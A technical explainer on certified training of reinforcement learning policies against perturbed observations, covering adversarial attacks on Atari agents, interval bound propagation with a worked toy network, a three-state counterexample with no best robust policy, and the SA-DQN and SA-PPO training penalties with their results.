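# Certified training of reinforcement learning policies against perturbed observations

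## Observations, policies and provable bounds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Modern agents use a neural network that takes in numbers from a camera or other sensors and outputs an action, or a score for each available action. In 2017 researchers showed that tiny changes to these input numbers can make a skilled agent fail, even though its surroundings have not changed. Certified training is one family of remedies, in which the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs within a stated distance of the true one and penalises the network wherever those bounds allow a bad action. If the training works, a mathematical proof covers every input error within that distance, including errors that nobody has tested.

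### Agents, rewards and policies

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. An observation is what the agent sees of the state. In Atari experiments it is typically the last four screen images, and for a simulated robot it is a list of joint angles and speeds. Most work on this subject assumes that the observation is the same as the state unless someone perturbs it.

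The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game. Theory and training mostly use a discounted version, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives earlier rewards more weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

A policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic one assigns a probability to each action. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

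A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-function of the best possible policy. It takes an observation and outputs one value per action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, and it stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer. The training program draws random transitions from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN requires a finite set of actions. An attacker can change the agent's choice by raising another action's value above that of the action the agent would otherwise pick.

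Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also suits continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Its network represents a stochastic policy directly, commonly by outputting the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent draws its action. The agent runs the current policy for some episodes, and a second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each state. An action's advantage is the amount by which it beat that estimate. Training then moves the policy network's weights along the gradient, the direction that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep each update small, PPO's objective gives no further gain for pushing the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues,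 2020), which framed the problem for most later work, used a band from 0.8 to 1.2 in its experiments.

### Attacks on what the agent sees

Researchers had known for some years that image classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully computed changes. In February 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested such changes on trained game-playing agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The agents played four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and had been trained with DQN and two other algorithms. The researchers altered each screen image before it reached the network, using the fast gradient sign method. This method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would weaken the agent's preference for its chosen action, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction.

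With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of ε = 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. One brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so saving the altered image in that format restores the original. An attacker would therefore have to change the values inside the program rather than hold something up to a camera. Other variants changed a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, the most effective of these painted a fake ball below the real one. The DQN agents were the most fragile. Perturbations computed on one network also hurt other networks trained for the same game, though less. A few months later, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) reported that very small perturbations also fooled Pong agents.

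Most later work models the attacker in the same way. When the environment is in state s, the attacker replaces the observation with some ŝ from a perturbation set B(s). The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment transitions from the true state s. Zhang and colleagues named this setup the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). B(s) usually contains everything within a distance ε of s, where ε is the attacker's budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, each number in the observation may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most ε. A single ε makes sense for pixels but less so for a robot whose inputs mix metres with radians, so *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) allows a separate limit for each input.

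Sensor error can play the role of the attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. Ordinary models of noisy sensors assign probabilities to the errors. A guarantee here must hold for the worst error in the set, however unlikely, so it also holds for the less harmful ones.

A trained agent can also fail in many other ways, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, sort by the part of the MDP that is uncertain. A motor may carry out a different action from the one the policy chose. The floor may be more slippery than in the simulator, which changes the transitions. Someone may corrupt the rewards or observations during training, so that the agent learns the wrong policy. A proof about observation errors at test time covers none of these.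 The distinction between observation errors and other failures is not always clear, though. Everett and colleagues mention an experiment in which an opposing agent that was free to push its rival around learned to distract it visually instead.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Proving that an action cannot change requires bounds on the network's outputs over the entire perturbation set. Testing inputs one by one cannot provide these bounds, because the set contains infinitely many inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of the methods that work. It replaces each input and activation with an interval and propagates the intervals layer by layer.

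Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out the two rules for passing intervals through a network. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. The layer processes the midpoints of the intervals like any other input, while the half-widths are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. A linear layer is usually followed by a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

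Take a toy Q-network with one input x, two hidden units and two actions:

- h1 = ReLU(2x − 0.5) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x)
- Q(a1) = 2·h1 + h2 and Q(a2) = h2 + 0.3

At the true observation x = 0.5, both hidden units equal 0.5, so Q(a1) = 1.5 and Q(a2) = 0.8, and the agent takes a1. An attacker can shift x by up to ε.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.35, 0.65] |
| h1 | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.8] |
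| h2 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.35, 0.65] |
| Q(a1), by IBP | [1.0, 2.0] | [0.75, 2.25] |
| Q(a2), by IBP | [0.7, 0.9] | [0.65, 0.95] |
| Q(a1), true range | [1.2, 1.8] | [1.05, 1.95] |

IBP gives a lower limit of 1.5 − 5ε for Q(a1) and an upper limit of 0.8 + ε for Q(a2). At ε = 0.1 these limits are 1.0 and 0.9, so Q(a1) is provably higher whatever the attacker does. At ε = 0.15 the intervals overlap and the proof fails. The two limits meet at ε = 0.7/6, or about 0.117.

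But the true limit is ε = 0.175, not 0.15. While both hidden units are positive, Q(a1) = 3x and Q(a2) = 1.3 − x, so a1 remains the chosen action until x drops to 0.325.

The missing part comes from IBP treating h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. The value 0.75 for Q(a1) combines h1 = 0.2, at x = 0.35, with h2 = 0.35, at x = 0.65, but no single x produces both. When x falls, h1 falls and h2 rises, and their effects on Q(a1) partly cancel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule for networks without nonlinear units. The exact half-width comes from multiplying the weights through all layers and then taking absolute values, whereas IBP takes absolute values in each layer before multiplying. In the toy network, the effect of x on Q(a1) is 4 through h1 and −1 through h2, so the exact half-width is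 |4 − 1|ε = 3ε, while IBP gives (4 + 1)ε = 5ε.

Gowal and colleagues bound the difference Q(a1) − Q(a2) directly at the last layer, since only the ranking of the actions matters. This adds little computation. Here the difference equals 2·h1 − 0.3 because h2 cancels, and its lower limit is 0.7 − 4ε. That limit is positive for every ε below 0.175, so the method recovers the full 0.175. It helps less in a deeper network, because the bounds on the earlier layers have already lost their cancellations.

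Convex relaxation bounds each unit in the network between two linear functions of the input, rather than two fixed numbers, so later layers can still cancel terms in x. If a ReLU's input is positive over the whole set, as in the toy network at ε = 0.15, the unit is linear there and the bounds are exact. The bounds lose precision only when the input can take either sign. At ε = 0.3, z = 2x − 0.5 ranges over [−0.1, 1.1], and the bent ReLU curve has to fit between two straight lines. Everett and colleagues use parallel lines, here 0.92z and 0.92(z + 0.1) after rounding. The gap between them is the looseness introduced by keeping the dependence on x. Computing exact bounds is impractical for larger networks because the problem is NP-complete, a class with no known fast general method. IBP, an approximation, takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Zhang and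 colleagues used a mixture of IBP and a tighter relaxation that can take about three times the computation of one pass, and the tightest relaxations are orders of magnitude slower.

### Three claims that look alike

An action certificate applies to one step. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines it through the largest perturbation size for which no perturbation up to that size changes the policy's action. Any size provably within that limit is a certified radius. For the toy network, plain IBP certifies a radius of about 0.117, while the true limit is 0.175. With continuous actions some change is almost unavoidable, so Zhang and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on how far the action can move. For agents with a finite set of actions, they report the action certification rate, which is the share of steps in an episode whose action provably stays the same.

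At run time the agent sees only the observation ŝ, not the true state s. Distance is symmetric, so if ŝ is within ε of s, then s is within ε of ŝ. The agent can therefore check whether it would take the same action everywhere within ε of ŝ. If so, it would also have taken that action at s.

A return certificate is a lower bound on an episode's total reward, or on its expectation, that holds even if the attacker interferes at every step. Sometimes it follows from action certificates. If every action along an episode is certified, the attacker cannot change any of them, and the agent collects its clean return, the return it earns without any attack. Zhang and colleagues achieved this on Pong, but their proof covers only the starting conditions they ran, and the game randomizes its starting conditions.

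A single uncertified step breaks the argument, because a different action leads to a different state and the rest of the episode then follows an unchecked path. Twenty uncertified steps with two possible actions at each give about a million action sequences to try. Continuous control is harder still, because a bound on the change in action limits the loss of reward only if one also knows how strongly the environment reacts. Wu and colleagues instead certify returns with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations and works with averages.

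An attacked return is the score an agent earns under a particular attack. Apart from sampling error, it is an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, so a weak attack makes the agent look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It earned about 3,168 without an attack, 2,915 under random noise of size 0.075, and 734 under the strongest of their five attacks with the same perturbation budget. In a similar example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 steps of gradient search, restarted ten times, found no harmful perturbation of a handwritten "eight", but an exhaustive search found one that the network classifies as a "two".

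### Why ordinary networks get useless certificates

Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents in the usual way on four Atari games and then computed certificates at ε = 1/255, one brightness level. The certification rate was 0.0 on every game. These agents were fragile, since attacks reduced the return on Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The certification rate was also 0.0 for a second Pong agent, which they had trained to resist perturbations found by gradient search, even though it kept a perfect 21.0 under attack. That agent may well be robust, but the bounds are too wide to prove it.

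The toy network illustrates a likely reason. Its single cancellation was enough to widen the interval for Q(a1) from 3ε to 5ε. A real network has hundreds of units per layer with weights of both signs, and most of their effects cancel, but IBP adds them all up. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact width divided by the IBP width, so a tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. Q(a1) in the toy network has a tightness of 0.6. For a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, they calculate a tightness of about 0.056, and tightness shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Training on attacked images barely helps. An image classifier trained that way at ε = 2/255 had a tightness of 0.001, so its IBP intervals were about a thousand times as wide as the exact ones. The same architecture trained on IBP bounds reached 0.803.

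Certified training can find weights for which the crude bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) are nearly right. Gowal and colleagues do this by combining the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst outputs that the intervals allow. They start with a perturbation size of ε = 0 and raise it slowly, since training is otherwise unstable. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, IBP alone could not rule out an error on 8.21% of the test images, and a far slower solver that searches exhaustively where necessary reduced this only to 8.05%.

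Tighter bounds have mostly not improved training in image classification, apparently because they make the optimisation harder. Zhang and colleagues still avoided pure IBP for their agents because others had reported that training with it was unreliable.

Limiting a network to weights that suit the intervals is a severe restriction, and it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues at 2/255, the classifier trained on attacked images got 81.2% of clean images right and the IBP-trained one 63.0%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, find that the leading methods for image classifiers still rely on IBP and still generally do far worse on clean data than conventional training. Earlier papers had reported a single setting for each method. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned the main methods over the whole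 range of compromises between clean and certified accuracy, much of the progress claimed in recent years shrank.

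## A three-state problem with no best robust policy

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a policy may not exist when an attacker alters the agent's observations. Their counterexample has three states and two actions, so it can be solved by hand.

### The worst attack on a fixed policy

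In a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), the attacker shows the agent an observation ŝ in place of the true state s. The agent draws its action from its policy's probabilities π(a | ŝ), while the reward R and the next state s′ depend on s. The attacker sees the true state and knows the policy. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses ŝ by a fixed rule from the current state alone. This restriction does not weaken the attacker against an agent without memory, because the attacker then faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the observations it shows.

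Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from s when the attacker does as much damage as it can. V satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s. For each observation the attacker might show, the right-hand side averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The attacker chooses the observation with the lowest average.

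V appears on both sides of the equation, but we can find it by repeated substitution. We start with any guess for the values, compute the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. For a given ŝ, the rewards are the same under both guesses and only the term γV(s′) differs, so the two averages differ by at most γd. Since this holds for every ŝ, the smallest averages also differ by at most γd. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by at most γ. This makes the operation a contraction, so every starting guess converges to the same solution. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of 100, about 920 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

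Finding the best policy is much harder than evaluating a given one. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proved that an attacker can compute the optimal attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time. Even approximating the best defence against observation attacks is NP-hard.

### Three states and two actions

In the counterexample the attacker may show any of the three states at any time, and the discount factor is 0.99. Both actions have certain outcomes:

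| True state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | stay, reward 0 | go to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | stay, reward 1 | go to S3, reward 0 |
| S3 | stay, reward 1 | go to S1, reward 0 |

The transition table in the paper's appendix contains misprints. For instance, it lists action 1 as moving the agent from S2 to S3, but the reward listed for action 1 in S2 applies only if the agent stays in S2. The dynamics above reproduce the values Zhang and colleagues give.

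An agent that sees the true state should take action 2 in S1 and action 1 in the other two states. It collects a reward of 1 at every step, so its return from any state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker can reduce this policy's return to 0. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows it S2, so it takes action 1, stays in S1 and gets no reward. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the attacker shows it S1, so it takes action 2 and gets no reward.

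The same attack works on six of the eight deterministic policies. These take action 1 on seeing some states and action 2 on seeing others, so the attacker can always bring about the wrong action. The other two policies ignore the observation, so the attacker cannot affect them. An agent that always takes action 1 has a return of 100 if it starts in S2 or S3, but if it starts in S1 it stays there forever and has a return of 0. An agent that always takes action 2 cycles through the three states and earns a reward of 1 on every third step. Its return from S1 satisfies V = 1 + 0.99³V, which gives 33.7.

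An agent can also choose its action by a fair coin flip at every step. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, so its expected reward is 0.5 per step and its expected return is 50 from every state, with or without an attack.

| Policy | Return without attack (S1, S2, S3) | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Action 2 on seeing S1, otherwise action 1 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
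| Always action 1 | 0, 100, 100 | the same as without attack |
| Always action 2 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | the same as without attack |
| Coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | the same as without attack |

Under attack, no deterministic policy does as well as the coin flip in all three states. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Here, randomness lets the agent eventually leave S1 without basing its actions on observations the attacker controls.

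### Why no policy is best in every state

No memoryless policy, meaning one that uses only the current observation, is best in every state. Such a policy would need a return of 100 from S2 and S3, because always taking action 1 achieves that. The reward at each step is at most 1, so a return of 100 requires a reward of 1 at every step, and in S2 and S3 only action 1 gives a reward. The attacker may show any of the three states there, so the policy would have to take action 1 with certainty whatever it observes. It would then also take action 1 in S1, and its return from S1 would be 0, less than the coin flip's 50.

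The best compromise depends on which state matters most. Since the attacker can always show the same state, a policy that varies with the observation cannot beat one that uses the same probabilities everywhere, so it is enough to consider a single number q, the probability of action 2 at every step. The coin flip (q = 0.5) is a poor choice. At q = 0.1 the returns from S1, S2 and S3 are about 61, 66 and 63, because the agent stays longer in S2 and S3, where action 1 earns a reward. About 61 is also the most that a memoryless policy can guarantee from S1. At q = 0.01 the agent stays even longer in S2 but also in S1, so the return from S1 falls to about 43 while the returns from S2 and S3 rise to about 85 and 71.

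### Known starts, memory and beliefs

The conflict between states disappears if the designer specifies how often episodes begin in each state. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, studied teams in which each agent faces its own attacker, but their argument also applies to a single agent. They weight each state's worst-case value by the probability that an episode starts there and look for the policy with the highest total. With finitely many states and actions, such a policy always exists. The possible action probabilities form a closed and bounded set, and the total changes continuously with them, so it reaches a maximum.

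Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in each of the three states. Action 1 leaves it where it is and action 2 moves it round the circle, so it remains equally likely to be in each state and earns (2 − q)/3 per step on average. The best memoryless policy is then to always take action 1 (q = 0), which gives an average return of 66.7. The return from S1 is still 0, so a guarantee on the average does not protect an episode that starts there.

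Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could be best in every state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to prove that it cannot. Such a policy would have to earn more than 0 from S1 when the attacker shows the true state. It must therefore, at some point, take action 2 with positive probability after seeing only S1 and taking only action 1. If the agent instead starts in S3 and the attacker shows S1 for the same number of steps, the agent has the same history, so it takes action 2 with the same probability and risks losing a reward. Its return from S3 is then below the 100 it would earn by always taking action 1.

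Memory can still help when the agent knows its starting state. If it starts in S1, it can take action 2 once and action 1 from then on. This earns the full 100 without using any observations, compared with about 61 for the best memoryless policy.

Kaplowitz and colleagues also measured the benefit on the first 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway. With the game's usual start, a fixed sequence of actions was already optimal, so changing the observations could not hurt the agent. They therefore chose two starting screens so similar that the attacker could make one look like the other with a budget of about 2.7 brightness levels per pixel, if spread evenly. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.817 when both sides had memory, and roughly 0.759 when neither did. But in a two-step game they designed, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. The method is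 also limited to short problems, because every two additional steps multiplied the time needed to solve their random test games by 20 to 30.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) uses memory to narrow down the true state. The agent starts with the set of all states within the attacker's budget of the first observation. After each action, it works out which states it could have reached from that set and keeps those within the budget of the new observation. It then takes the action whose lowest Q-value over the remaining states is highest. The true state always stays in the set if the agent knows the budget and the possible transitions. In large environments, finding the exact set takes too much computation, so a recurrent network trained on random play under random attacks guesses a handful of possible states instead. These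 guesses are not guaranteed to include the true state.

Later work also recovers a policy that is best in every state by assuming that no allowed perturbation changes the optimal action. The three-state example violates this assumption, because the attacker can make S1 look like S2.

### A bound on the loss

Much of certified training tries to make the agent's actions depend as little as possible on the perturbation, which is a simpler aim than finding the best robust policy. Zhang and colleagues justify this aim with a theorem about total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if there are only two actions, and an agent takes action 2 with probability 0.3 when it sees one state and 0.5 when it sees another, the distance between its two action distributions is 0.2.

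Let D be the largest distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). By the theorem, the optimal attack lowers the expected return from any state by at most αD, where the constant α depends only on the discount factor and Rmax, the largest absolute reward.

The proof adds up two effects. The attack changes the probabilities of the agent's current action, and so its immediate reward. It also leads the agent into different states, where later rewards differ. In the original theorem, the two effects together give

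α = 2Rmax [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²].

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the first term lacks a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The proof averages the immediate loss over the states that the agent visits, using weights that sum to 1. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … in a return sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the average needs multiplying by that amount. The corrected constant is

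α = 2Rmax [1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)²] = 2Rmax/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the correction raises α only from 19,802 to 20,000. With heavier discounting, the original theorem can be false. For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a wrong move, then −1 on that step and every later one. If an attack raises the probability of a wrong move from 0 to 0.1 at every step, the return falls from 2 to about 1.27, a loss of about 0.73. The original theorem bounds the loss at 0.6, and the corrected one at 0.8.

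Even the corrected bound is rarely useful as a return certificate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 100. The bound, 20,000 × D, exceeds 100 as soon as D exceeds 0.005. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward halves Rmax without changing any loss, but this raises the threshold only to 0.01. The theorem then rules out a total loss only if the agent's action probabilities shift by less than one percentage point in every state and for every allowed observation.

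Part of the reason is that tiny differences can add up to a large loss when they recur at every step. In the three-state example, suppose an agent takes action 2 with probability 0.005 when it sees S1, and otherwise always takes action 1. Starting from S3, it earns 100 without an attack. An attacker who shows S1 whenever the agent is in S2 or S3, and S2 once the agent reaches S1, cuts this to about 67. The loss is about 33, while the bound is 100. The bound must also hold for environments where one wrong action is irreversible, so it can be far too pessimistic for those where the agent soon recovers.

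The theorem provides better support for a training penalty. Lowering D lowers the bound for any α, so the training program can drop α and use a penalty weight chosen by experiment. Andam and colleagues say earlier methods generally did this because such large constants would let the penalty overwhelm the reward. They also prove a version of the bound that replaces the maximum distance over all states with the average over states visited without an attack. Training programs can estimate this average from ordinary episodes, but a bound computed from that estimate is not proven.

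Andam and colleagues then restored the constant to training. Their program adjusts the penalty's weight to keep the estimated bound below a chosen fraction of the clean return. To make this workable, they estimated Rmax from recent episodes, rescaled the penalty's gradient and left out a term for the change in policy between updates. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the most damaging attack lowered the agent's return by less than 4%, from 4,983 to 4,802. On Hopper, the most damaging attack lowered the return by 53%, from 2,276 to 1,074, although the permitted loss was 20%.

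## SA-DQN and SA-PPO: penalising actions that could change

Zhang and colleagues turned the total variation bound into a training method by penalising the agent wherever its action could change. They added such a penalty to three standard algorithms and prefixed each name with SA, for state-adversarial. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG train agents with continuous actions, and SA-DQN trains agents with a finite set of actions.

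### Three penalties

Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so for PPO, Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Total variation distance never exceeds √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

In a PPO agent, the policy network computes the mean μ(s) of the action's normal distribution, while the standard deviation σ is the same in every state. When two normal distributions differ only in their means, the KL divergence reduces to

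KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

The sum runs over the components of the action, such as the forces on a robot's joints. A shift in the mean counts for less when the policy's actions already vary more. For example, if an action has one component with σ = 0.5 and a perturbation shifts its mean by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.02. This bounds the total variation distance at 0.1, and the actual distance is about 0.08.

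For each state s the agent visits, SA-PPO takes the largest KL divergence that any observation in the perturbation set B(s) can cause, and its penalty is the sum of these values. The theorem concerns the worst of all states, but a sum over visited states is easier to optimise. The penalty therefore does not directly penalise changes in the policy's actions in states that never come up during training.

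Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy network that gives one action for each observation. A critic network estimates Q(s, a), and training moves the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Total variation distance doesn't distinguish small changes in a deterministic action from large ones. Two policies that choose forces of 0.500 and 0.501 never take the same action, so the distance between them is 1, the same as for two opposite forces. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each action as if it had normal noise with standard deviation σ added to it. For two nearby actions, the total variation distance is then about 0.4d/σ, where d is the Euclidean distance between the actions. (The paper has twice this constant because its proof omits a factor of ½, but the penalty weight absorbs any constant.) The SA-DDPG penalty is the largest d over each state's perturbation set,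 summed over a batch of states.

For DQN, the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Such a jump gives training no gradient to follow, so SA-DQN works with the Q-values instead. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value at the true observation. The penalty for a state is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner maximum is the largest amount by which any other action's Q-value can exceed that of a* within the perturbation set. If it is positive, an attacker can change the action. The penalty is a hinge loss with a small positive margin c. Once the Q-value of a* is at least c higher than every other action's across the whole perturbation set, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

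In the toy network from the first section, with x = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the attacker can show the network x = 0.3, where a2 leads a1 by 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1, and training would change the weights to reduce it. With ε = 0.1, a1 always leads by at least 0.3, so for c = 0.1 the penalty is already at its minimum.

None of the three penalties depends on whether the action is good; only the ordinary loss trains the agent to earn reward. An agent that ignored its observations and always took the same action would incur the lowest possible penalty in SA-PPO and SA-DDPG.

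The hinge loss treats a* like the correct label in image classification. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) had already used this similarity, but with two networks. An ordinary Q-network learns which actions are best, and a student network learns alongside it to imitate its choices. Since the Q-network's actions serve as labels, the student can be trained with robust methods for classifiers, including certified ones. SA-DQN uses a single network. The penalty approach also works for continuous actions, where there is no finite list of labels to imitate.

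### Finding the worst observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over infinitely many observations, and the program has to estimate this maximum at every update. For SA-PPO, gradient ascent cannot start at the true observation s. The KL divergence has its minimum value of 0 at ŝ = s, so the gradient there is also 0 and the search does not move.

Suppose the first output of the toy network is the mean of an action with σ = 0.5. Near x = 0.5 this output equals 3x, so the KL divergence is 18(x − 0.5)². Its slope is 0 at x = 0.5 but 0.36 at x = 0.51, so a small shift away from x = 0.5 is enough to start the search.

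Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) provides the push by adding random noise to every step:

ŝ ← proj[ ŝ + η∇KL(ŝ) + √(2η/β) ξ ]

Here η is the step size, ξ is normal noise, β controls the amount of noise, and proj moves the result back into B(s) if needed. Zhang and colleagues ran 10 such steps per update for PPO and 5 for DDPG. An attacker could use any observation the search finds, so the KL divergence at that observation is a lower bound on the true maximum. In the toy example with ε = 0.1, the true maximum is 0.18, at either end of the interval, but a search that stopped at x = 0.56 would return only about 0.065. Training on such underestimates can leave harmful observations that the search missed.

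Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum. It bounds each component of the mean from below and above, so the component's shift cannot exceed the distance from μ(s) to the farther bound. These distances replace the true shifts in the KL formula. For the toy network at ε = 0.1, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the range [1.0, 2.0] instead of the true [1.2, 1.8], so the penalty becomes 0.5 instead of 0.18. Because the formula squares the shift, overestimating the shift by a factor of 1.7 overestimates the penalty by a factor of 2.8. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing IBP with a tighter relaxation.

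The SA-DQN and SA-PPO paper states that minimising the upper bound is guaranteed to minimise the original penalty. The actual guarantee is only that the penalty cannot exceed the bound, and the weights that minimise the bound may not minimise the penalty.

In a second paper, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) computed both solvers' estimates while training with convex relaxation and found a huge gap between them. The true maximum lies between the two. Part of the gap comes from SGLD's weak search, because power iteration gave a better estimate in one step than SGLD did in ten. Power iteration starts from a random direction, so it avoids the flat spot.

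Andam and colleagues also found a bug in the original SGLD code. It makes the noise too small early in training, when the budget is still close to 0, so the search barely leaves the true observation. Later researchers built on this code and inherited the bug. The 2020 SGLD results presumably also come from the faulty version.

SA-DQN does not have the flat spot, because the difference between two Q-values usually has a nonzero gradient at the true observation. Its search-based version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the observation back into B(s) whenever a step takes it outside.

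### One round of training

A round of SA-PPO goes as follows:

1. The agent acts for 2,048 steps under its current policy, with true observations, and the program records what happens.
2. The program trains the critic on these records and computes the advantage of each action.
3. It sets the current budget εₜ according to a fixed schedule.
4. It draws 64 of the recorded states and computes the ordinary PPO loss. For each of these states it also estimates the largest KL divergence within εₜ, by SGLD or by relaxation.
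5. It adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the PPO loss plus κ times the penalty.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has gone through the records ten times, then starts a new round with the new policy.

No attacker interferes with the episodes themselves. Perturbed observations appear only in the penalty, and with relaxation the program never constructs a particular one.

The budget rises linearly from 0 to its full value over the first three quarters of training and then stays there. SA-DQN starts raising the budget later, after training without the penalty for the first 1.5 million of its 6 million frames. The budget then rises over the next 4 million frames and stays at its full value for the last 500,000. SA-DDPG trains without the penalty for the first half of its 2 million steps.

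Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weight κ by trial, from values between 0.003 and 1 for PPO and between 0.005 and 0.02 for DQN. For DDPG they tried values up to 1,000. For SA-PPO they kept the other settings from ordinary PPO. A benchmark library, *RobustRLlib* (2026), still uses the penalty and combines it with training against a learned adversary. For the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d, it uses the same budgets as in 2020 and a weight of 0.3.

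The extra computation matters most for image inputs. On one graphics card, an Atari agent took about 15 hours to train with ordinary DQN, 40 hours with the search-based penalty and 50 hours with the relaxation penalty. For small robot controllers, much of the training time goes into simulating the robot. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues found that PPO with the relaxation penalty took nearly twice as long as ordinary PPO.

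### Results on Atari games

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on four games with a budget of ε = 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel. Their PGD attack searches for an observation that makes the agent choose an action other than its usual one. Each cell below gives the clean return, then the return under ten steps of this attack.

| | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
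| DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 | 45,534 / 0 |
| DQN trained with half the frames attacked | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
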